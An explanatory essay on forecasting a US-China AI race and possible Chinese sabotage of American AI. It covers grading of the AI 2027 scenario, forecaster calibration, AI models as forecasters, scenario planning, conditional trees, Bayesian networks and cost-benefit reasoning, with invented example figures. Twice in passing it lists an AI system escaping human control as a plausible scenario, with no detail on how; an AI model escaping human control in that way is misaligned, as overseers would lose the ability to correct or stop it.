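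Failed diplomacy is usually easier to confirm than cyber sabotage, though not always. Someone checking a forecast in 1963 would have concluded that Kennedy had made no trade over the missiles in Turkey, because that part of the deal was still secret.

### Officials who read the forecast

A published forecast can also change what happens. Suppose the chance of sabotage is 40% if American companies keep their present security, and a forecast of 40% persuades the government to pay for better security, which halves the risk. If no attack follows, critics will call the forecast a false alarm, although it may have prevented the attack. A forecast could also make an attack more likely, because Chinese officials who read American predictions of Chinese sabotage might conclude that Washington was preparing to strike first.

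Vice President Vance has read *AI 2027*. In 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well. Some readers took his answer as a sign that the story had reinforced the idea of a race. Others thought it remarkable that a vice president would treat a pause as a real possibility. American officials had worried about technological competition with China for years before *AI 2027*, so his answer is weak evidence of its influence in either direction.

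The story reached the Chinese public in a different form. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes more than 60 mainland Chinese media sources on four Western works, including *AI 2027* and *Superintelligence Strategy*. The research, done on a GovAI fellowship, found urgent and credible summaries of the safety arguments, but the coverage often avoided sensitive subjects such as US-China competition and Communist Party control. Chinese readers who learned about *AI 2027* this way may have heard much less about stolen weights and sabotage than about AI escaping human control. Officials can read the original, and media coverage doesn't show what they made of it. There seems to be no public evidence that either government has changed a decision because of the story.

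A forecaster can allow for her own influence on events by making the forecast conditional on no one responding to it. The AI Futures Project adopted a broader condition in August 2026. Its forecasts of AI milestones now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down (*Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, 2026). The group admits that it had been unclear about this, since its supplementary materials implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns while some of its forecasters assumed there would be none.

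Under the new condition, a policy inspired by the forecasts can't make them wrong. But if governments intervene even mildly and a milestone comes late, nobody will be able to tell how much of the delay was due to the policy and how much to a bad forecast.

### The record on world politics

The older evidence on political forecasting is mixed, and accuracy depended heavily on how far ahead people were forecasting. In Tetlock's two decades of research, political experts' accuracy fell toward chance at about five years. Forecasters did much better in the tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock's team won, and its best members became known as superforecasters. However, most of the tournament questions closed within about a year.

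Intelligence analysts also forecast better than their famous failures suggest. David Mandel and Alan Barnes (2014) checked about 1,500 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them well calibrated overall. When the analysts erred, they were usually too cautious, giving middling probabilities when they could have been more certain. This is better evidence about analysts in general than one bad estimate on Cuba, but it is still weak evidence of how well they can forecast a secret decision to attack, because routine reports contain many easier questions.

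Some long-range forecasts have held up. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Expertise can therefore help over decades on some subjects, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones. Sabotage of a rival's AI shares features with both nuclear proliferation and border changes, since it depends on slow preparation, like a weapons program, and on a sudden political decision.

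### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared 15 numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened, and estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places at the end of 2027, 32 months after publication, would take about 49 months (32 / 0.65) and happen in mid-2029. The group judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace.

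| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns revenue at a rate of $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | The top American companies were 0–2 months apart |

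The 65% depends on how the group averaged its results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. A simple average of the 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. One prediction could also be graded two ways, because the graph the group had published contained an error. By one of METR's measures, based on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, progress was at 104% of the pace in the group's forecasting model but 66% of the pace in the graph.

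In August the group raised its estimate to 70–90%. AI progress may have sped up, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second grading left out some older predictions, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025.

The August grading was also the first to cover a major political prediction, that China would begin to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026. The forecasters write that they are not China experts but would probably have heard if this had happened, and they count the scenario's mid-2026 section as "more of a miss." Some details in that section were more accurate. Chinese models seemed to be about four months behind instead of the predicted six, and 12% still looked like a reasonable estimate of China's share of computing power. The group's largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, though it suspects it chose a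 poor survey question to measure this.

A pace of 75% is a sensible way to describe a trend such as revenue, which is likely to reach a given level eventually, but it is much less suitable for a decision. If China has not nationalized its AI research by the predicted date, it may do so later or never. A grader who treats every missing event as late can keep calling a scenario "roughly on track" for a long time. The theft of Agent-2 is dated February 2027, and the sabotage and treaty proposals come later still, so the gradings do not cover the steps that matter most here.

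The group also had to judge its own wording. One reader objected to its verdict on a passage about companies updating their models "frequently," because the group had never specified how often. Outsiders can reduce this problem by agreeing on precise questions beforehand. In June 2025, two months after the scenario appeared, *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced a Metaculus series that turns the scenario's claims about AI capabilities, the geopolitical race and government oversight into forecasting questions. The scenario's authors advised on the questions, but anyone can answer them.

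### Experts on the pace of AI

The pace of AI progress affects almost every step in a forecast about an AI race, and experts have a poor record of predicting parts of it. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI specialists, economists, superforecasters and others about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute's report, says that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. It had found the same error among both experts and superforecasters in an earlier study of three other benchmarks.

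GPT-5.2's score of 33% is less dramatic than it looks. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems between them. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so changing the problems could change the score a lot.

Forecasters don't always err in the same direction. A survey early in 2025 asked people how AI would develop that year. Their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted 88% by the end of the year, slightly above the actual figure of 81%.

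If forecasters underestimate AI progress, they will expect a crisis over superintelligence too late, and their probability of sabotage by 2028 will tend to be too low. Programming benchmarks don't measure China's willingness to attack, so they can't show whether forecasters underestimate that too. It would therefore be a mistake to correct for this error by raising the probability of every step in the chain.

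### AI forecasters in an unfolding war

AI models could in principle provide many more forecasts, since researchers can ask them as many questions as they like. But models may already have read about past events in their training data, and telling them to pretend otherwise doesn't reliably work. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) avoided this problem by using the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began in February 2026, after the models' training had ended. The researchers chose 11 moments over eight days, gave the models only news published before each one, and asked 42 questions whose answers could be checked against later events.

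At the first of these moments, the day before the American strikes began, American forces had gathered near Iran while negotiators met in Geneva and Omani mediators reported progress. All the models' answers included the possibility that strikes were imminent. But on a separate question about whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave the talks considerable weight and described the buildup as a bargaining tactic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated diplomacy much less likely, on the grounds that a buildup of that size would be hard to reverse without losing credibility.

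This case is unusually close to an AI race because the attack was prepared during negotiations, but one case can't show which model forecasts better. Across the study, Li and colleagues found the models more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals and the behavior of several governments at once. Forecasts of sabotage and diplomacy fall mostly in the second group.

Li and colleagues allowed at least a week for each question and recorded a "no" if the event hadn't happened by the time they wrote. They warn that in a continuing war, a "no" may only mean "not yet." For example, a forecast of a ground invasion within two months could look wrong in March and still be proved right by an invasion in April.

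One of the 42 questions was explicitly conditional. It asked whether Iran, if it retaliated, would be more likely to bomb Israeli and American territory indiscriminately than to target American bases. Iran retaliated the same day, so the question did not lapse. Forecasters could build up a record of conditional forecasts if conditions resolved this quickly, but a condition such as "if talks on AI fail" may stay open for years.

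An AI forecaster may also draw on beliefs its user doesn't know about. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents invented evidence about an attack on an island in 2028 and asked whether the attacker had a better than even chance of decisive success. The evidence was identical each time, and the true chance was 58%, but Yang named the countries as China and Taiwan or as Turkey and Cyprus, or left them unnamed. The agents answered yes most often for Turkey and least often for China, matching their earlier judgments of which attacker was most and least likely to succeed.

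A forecaster who knows something about Taiwan should use it, so this isn't necessarily bad reasoning. But it is a problem when an official asks what a set of intelligence reports implies and the model's answer partly reflects its prior assumptions. The official can check for this by changing the names and running the analysis again. A group of human forecasters could run the same test by giving half its members a scenario about China and the other half an otherwise identical one about two unnamed countries.

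ForecastBench is a larger, continuing test. According to the research organization Epoch AI, it compares AI models with superforecasters and the general public at forecasting events that have not happened yet. The questions come from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. When ForecastBench began in 2024, the models did substantially worse than expert human forecasters, but they have improved a lot since, so that result is a poor guide to today's systems. Many questions resolve, so the sample is large enough, but few of them are about anything like a secret decision in Beijing.

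### From short questions to long chains

Direct tests of conditional forecasts about world politics seem rare. The nearest substitute is a study by Paleka and colleagues, which found that AI models with more consistent conditional probabilities also tended to be more accurate, but it covered questions only a few months ahead. So the case for trusting a forecaster's long chain of conditional forecasts usually rests on her record with separate, short-term questions.

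An error too small to notice on short questions can matter in a chain. Suppose that events to which she gives 90% really happen 85% of the time. Detecting this would take roughly

4 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 144

resolved questions. If she then multiplies four steps at 90%, she gets 66%, but the correct answer is 52% if her error is the same at every step. If she is too cautious instead, like the Canadian analysts, and her 90% events happen 95% of the time, the correct answer is 81%.

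Forecasters with good short-range records lose some of their usual advantages when they estimate the later steps of a scenario. They normally read the latest news and revise often, but to estimate the fifth step of a chain they have to imagine the news that would have arrived by then. If talks did collapse in March 2028, the chance of sabotage by September would become an ordinary short-range question, and their records would be a good reason to ask them. In 2026, those records are better evidence for their forecasts of whether the talks will open than for their forecasts of sabotage after a collapse.

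Forecasters can build more relevant records by putting dates on the early steps and scoring them as they come due, as the Metaculus series on *AI 2027* makes possible. Scoring each subject separately would help, because a single average would hide the fact that the scenario's early predictions about automated coding were good but its prediction about the Chinese leadership was not. A forecaster who had correctly predicted several Chinese decisions on export controls or military exercises would be more credible on sabotage than one with an excellent record of predicting programming test results.

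## Whether planners should attach numbers to scenarios

If it takes years to find out whether a forecaster's probabilities are any good, planners may do better without them. Many planners already describe several futures and prepare for each without saying which is most likely. Other analysts think this only hides the probabilities, because anyone who prepares more for one future than another must have some view of how likely each is.

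### Several futures and no ratings

The oil company Shell made this way of planning famous. In the early 1970s, its planners wrote scenarios ranging from oil-producing states restricting supply to continued growth with no crisis (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, *Polyscene*, 2026). When the embargo came in 1973, Shell's leaders had already thought through a disruption, although nobody had told them how likely it was.

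Scenario planners call a story plausible if it can happen, even if it probably won't. A story should also be consistent, bear on the decision and challenge what the organization expects. The stories in a set should differ in structure rather than vary one future, and planners treat them all as equally plausible. The argument for leaving out probabilities is that a manager who sees 60% beside one story may stop thinking about the others.

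Shell is only one case, though, and companies whose scenarios missed the embargo did not become known for their scenarios. Abdelwahed and colleagues say the evidence that scenario planning counters bias is mixed. They also built a program that generates sets of scenarios without ranking them. Starting from the relations among six countries in January 2021, and allowing up to five events per scenario, it produced scenarios with wars between five of the 15 possible pairs, including all three wars that broke out among those countries by January 2026. That is reassuring for a planner who fears surprises, although the researchers designed the program after the wars had begun. But the other two wars did not happen, and if a planner in 2021 could prepare for only two or three of the five, the program would not have helped them choose.

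A current example is *The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, which has five scenarios with two endings each, including one scenario about an arms race and one about diplomacy. The think tank considered giving them likelihoods but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to think about each possible future and the decisions that lead there, not about which was more probable.

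CFG still relied on judgments of likelihood. It began with nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI can greatly speed up AI research and whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, have a binding agreement that restricts AI development. Nine conditions allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. For example, it dropped an arms race without automated AI research because it thought AI would probably not become a national security priority without such automation. This amounts to assigning a low conditional probability. One of CFG's main conclusions is also that futures without disruption are "unlikely."

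Readers can't infer CFG's probabilities from its set of scenarios. Diplomacy is the subject of one scenario in five, but that doesn't mean CFG gives it a 20% probability. CFG also left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale harm. It said it did this because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because harmless outcomes are unlikely. A reader who treated the set as a representative sample would therefore overestimate the likelihood of misuse.

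*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review RAND published in April 2026, gives planners similar advice. It recommends concentrating on plausible, consequential and challenging scenarios, especially those that lack preparation, instead of debating precise probabilities. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without waiting for experts to agree on how likely one is. The review proposes treating the arrival of AGI the same way, since no forecaster has a record of predicting it. The review contains no new data, and language models wrote most of its text under the researchers' direction. It is about AGI rather than sabotage, but the argument applies at least as well to a secret decision in Beijing.

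The best reply is that too many scenarios are "plausible and consequential." Chinese cyber sabotage is, but so are a missile strike on a data center, a Russian attack and an AI system that escapes control, and no budget covers full protection against all of them. Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that pointing to a possible catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. They also want forecasters to answer more conditional questions, because an official who learns that an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They object to planning around a single estimate, not to probabilities in general.

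### What words leave out

Planners can use words such as "likely" instead of numbers, but people understand these words very differently. Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes a March 1951 American intelligence estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year a "serious possibility." A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds he had in mind, and Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

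Kent and a colleague drew up a chart to fix the meanings. "Probable" meant about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each with a margin on either side. The chart would have prevented the misunderstanding over Yugoslavia, but it is too coarse to show some of the differences in a chain of forecasts. "Probably not" covers 20–40%, so it applies both to Delaney's 25% and to the 39% that results when his three steps share a cause. His figures for a delay without an American retreat give 16.8%, which falls in the gap between "almost certainly not" and "probably not".

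Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets," thought such definitions gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers would miss the intended meaning however carefully he defined his terms. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. A later CIA survey by Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant but much disagreement about many other expressions.

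Kent also made an exception that supports the opponents of numbers. When something is important but analysts have no basis for estimating its chances, he wanted them to call it "possible" without any qualifier, so that readers would know to make contingency plans. An analyst who knows nothing about Beijing's intentions could reasonably describe Chinese sabotage this way. She should then also avoid calling it a "serious" or "distinct" possibility, since those adjectives suggest odds without stating them.

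The strongest evidence for numbers comes from Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They used 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions about world politics, from the tournaments that Tetlock's team won. They calculated the forecasters' Brier scores, then rounded every forecast to one of a few categories and calculated the scores again. With two categories, for instance, forecasts below 50% became 25% and those above became 75%.

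| Categories | Average increase in Brier score, all forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two, like "we judge that it will" or "will not" | 31.4% | 562% |
| Three, like low, medium and high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Seven, as US intelligence guidelines define them | 0.7% | 6.1% |

A higher Brier score is worse, so rounding reduced accuracy in every row. The superforecasters' percentage increases look large partly because their original scores were close to zero. For most people, seven words with published definitions did almost as well as exact percentages. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against vague language than against a well-defined scale.

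The study didn't test what people do when they have only words, because the forecasters always entered numbers, which the researchers rounded afterward. On average, the forecasts came 76 days before a question closed. Friedman and colleagues point out that their data can't show whether precision helps with forecasts several years ahead, which a scenario about 2028 requires. They also quote an objection from a leading intelligence textbook, that it is unclear what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction." For some decisions, the two estimates don't differ in any other way.

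### What a budget implies

Even if planners don't write down a probability, their spending decisions limit which probabilities they can consistently believe. Suppose a security measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $5 billion in losses if China attacked (both figures are invented). On average, it would pay for itself only if the chance of an attack were at least 20%. An official who bought it while putting the chance at 2% would be inconsistent, unless she cared about something the $5 billion leaves out.

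Opponents of numbers can reply that spending reveals only a limit on the probability, not the probability itself. Officials also differ in their aims and constraints, so two who accept the same forecast could reasonably make different choices. A planner can also follow a well-known rule that uses no probabilities, which is to work out how much she would regret each choice in each future and make the choice whose worst regret is smallest. If she buys the measure and no attack comes, she regrets $1 billion. If she doesn't buy it and an attack comes, she regrets $4 billion, which is the $5 billion loss minus the $1 billion she saved. The rule therefore favors buying the measure, since its worst regret is smaller.

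But this rule implicitly gives the two futures equal weight, which is sensible in a discussion but can lead to heavy overspending in a budget. With two choices and two futures, the planner buys the measure if it costs less than half the loss it would prevent, just as she would if she thought the chance of an attack was 50%. She would therefore pay up to $2.5 billion, even though a 20% chance of an attack justifies only $1 billion.

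### Choosing early events with a conditional tree

Planners can also look for early events that would indicate which future they are heading toward, rather than leaving scenarios unrated or relying on a single percentage. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way of finding such events for the Forecasting Research Institute. The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and involved 21 AI experts and a group of skilled generalist forecasters, according to Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024). Its final question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The researchers looked for nearer events whose outcomes would most change the forecast, and Metaculus later invited the public to forecast the final question both with and without each of the best four.

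A planner could do the same for Chinese sabotage. Suppose she starts with the final question, such as whether Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by the end of 2030, and gives it an invented probability of 25%. She then asks experts which events by the end of 2027 would change their minds. For each event, she estimates how likely it is and what her forecast would become if it did or didn't happen. The two new forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, must average 25%. She can compare the events by squaring the shift from 25% in each case and taking the weighted average. This equals the improvement she should expect in her Brier score from learning whether the event happened.

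| Event by the end of 2027 | Chance that it happens | Forecast if it does | Forecast if it doesn't | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators find Chinese access to AI data centers that has no obvious use for spying | 10% | 60% | 21.1% | 0.0136 |
| A credible document reveals a Chinese sabotage plan | 1% | 90% | 24.3% | 0.0043 |
| The US-China incident channel is working | 50% | 20% | 30% | 0.0025 |

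The leaked document would change her forecast most, but it is so unlikely to appear that watching for it is worth less than a third as much as watching for the access. The incident channel is the most uncertain of the three, but she would learn little about sabotage from it either way. After choosing the first event, she builds the rest of the tree by choosing the next question on each branch. If investigators find the access, the next question might be whether more access appears after companies remove it. If they don't, she may learn more from the state of the talks.

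The method depends on people knowing how they would react to news they haven't received. Nobody will find out soon whether the best events in the study were informative, because its final question stays open until 2100. The forecasts in a tree also assume only that people have learned an event happened, so they don't show what making it happen would achieve.

### Linking events in a Bayesian network

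Every yes-or-no question doubles the number of branches in a conditional tree. A Bayesian network represents linked events more compactly. The forecaster draws each event as a point and adds an arrow from one event to another where the first directly affects the second. The arrows must not form a loop. She then needs each event's probability only for each combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. By the chain rule, ten yes-or-no events could require as many as 1,023 probabilities. If no event has more than two arrows pointing to it, 35 are enough.

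Here is a small network with invented figures. There is an even chance that the AI race is close. If it is, talks have a 90% chance of failing, and China has a 60% chance of having disruptive access to American data centers. If it isn't, those chances are 60% and 30%. The probability of sabotage is 40% if talks fail and China has access, 10% if talks succeed and China has access, 5% if talks fail and China lacks access, and zero otherwise. Weighting these cases by their likelihood makes the overall probability of sabotage about 17%.

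If investigators discover that China has the access, the probability of sabotage doubles to 34%. The probability of a close race also rises from 50% to 67%, because access is more common in close races, and that raises the chance that talks fail from 75% to 80%. No arrow connects access and talks, but news about one still changes the forecast of the other. A planner working from a list of separate probabilities would probably have changed only the figure for sabotage.

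The network's probabilities are unreliable if its arrows are wrong or incomplete. For example, if hostility between the two governments affects both the talks and the decision to attack, and the forecaster leaves it out, her probabilities will be wrong even if her arithmetic is correct. Publishing the diagram makes such an omission easier for a critic to find.

Evidence that these networks improve political forecasts is thin. Martin (2026), in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, tested them on 694,442 forecasts that 9,480 people had made about 303 questions in the same tournaments that Friedman and colleagues used. But the points in his networks were features of each forecast, not events such as failed talks and sabotage. The networks used features such as the forecast's value, its distance from the group's combined forecast, the number of days until the question closed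 and the forecaster's past accuracy to predict whether the event in the question would happen.

Martin compared the networks with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, and with the group's combined forecast by itself. The formula for the combined forecast takes an average that gives more weight to recent estimates, accurate forecasters and people who update often. It then moves the average away from 50%, so that 25%, for example, becomes 16%. The combined forecast did best, followed by the networks and then logistic regression. The combined forecast scored 0.985 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means every forecast for an event that happened was higher than every forecast for one that didn't.

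Martin had expected the more complex networks to beat the combined forecast. He thinks they probably did worse than he expected because he had to sort continuous numbers into categories, which loses information, as rounding did in Friedman's study. His result is a good reason to average forecasts about individual events. It doesn't show whether a network linking talks, access and sabotage would help, partly because he excluded conditional questions.

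### Ranges and warning signs

The simplest method is to give a range and list what would change it. A range can come from different experts or from one person's answers under different assumptions, and the forecaster needs to say which. In the earlier example about secret plans, giving only a best guess of 31% would have hidden that the forecast ran from 16% to 46% depending on how likely a plan was.

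Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing concrete signs that a plan needs review, such as AI systems automating more than half of AI research, but they caution against letting these signs trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed thresholds that once seemed remarkable, including professional examinations, and policy changed little each time. When AI reaches a threshold, people argue about whether it matters, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could foresee. A practical compromise is to require that, when a sign appears, officials meet by a certain date to decide whether to act.

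### Paying to harden data centers

Suppose an American agency is deciding how much to spend on protecting AI data centers. A serious Chinese cyberattack during the period would cost $10 billion if the agency did nothing. Three forecasters put the chance of such an attack at 10%, 25% and 45%. The agency can buy up to three measures, each preventing a further share of the loss. All the figures are invented.

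| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Average saving at 10% | At 25% | At 45% | Pays for itself above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic repairs | $0.1 billion | 20% | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion | 5% |
| Hardening | $1 billion | 50% | $0.5 billion | $1.25 billion | $2.25 billion | 20% |
| Backup site | $1.5 billion | 20% | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.9 billion | 75% |

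The agency should make the basic repairs and skip the backup site whichever forecaster is right, so for these two measures it could follow RAND's advice and not debate the probability. Hardening pays for itself at a probability of 20%, so it would waste money at 10% but be a good investment at 25%. The agency therefore needs to decide whether the probability is above 20%, but not whether it is 25% or 45%.

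The agency could easily get this wrong if the forecasters used coarse categories. If they had to choose between "likely" and "unlikely," all three would choose "unlikely," and the agency could not tell that they disagreed about the hardening.

The other figures matter as much as the probability. If the hardening prevented only 25% of the loss, it would pay for itself only above 40%, so the difference between 25% and 45% would determine whether it was worth buying. The agency also has to use the probability of the right event. If 45% is the chance that China attempts any disruption, and only a third of attempts would cause the $10 billion loss, the relevant figure is 15% and the hardening isn't worth buying.

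The agency can also calculate how much a better forecast is worth. If it thinks the three forecasters are equally likely to be right, buying the hardening produces an average net gain of about $333 million. If it could first learn which forecaster was right, it would skip the hardening in the 10% case, and its average net gain would rise to $500 million. It should therefore be willing to pay up to about $167 million for that knowledge. It should pay nothing for a study that could only tell it whether 25% or 45% was correct, because it would buy the hardening in either case.

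The agency could also get a better forecast by waiting for a warning sign, but this helps only if there is still time to act. If the hardening takes 18 months to install and China would attack within six months of a collapse in talks, the agency can't use the collapse as its signal to begin. It would need an earlier sign or have to decide with the forecasts it already has.
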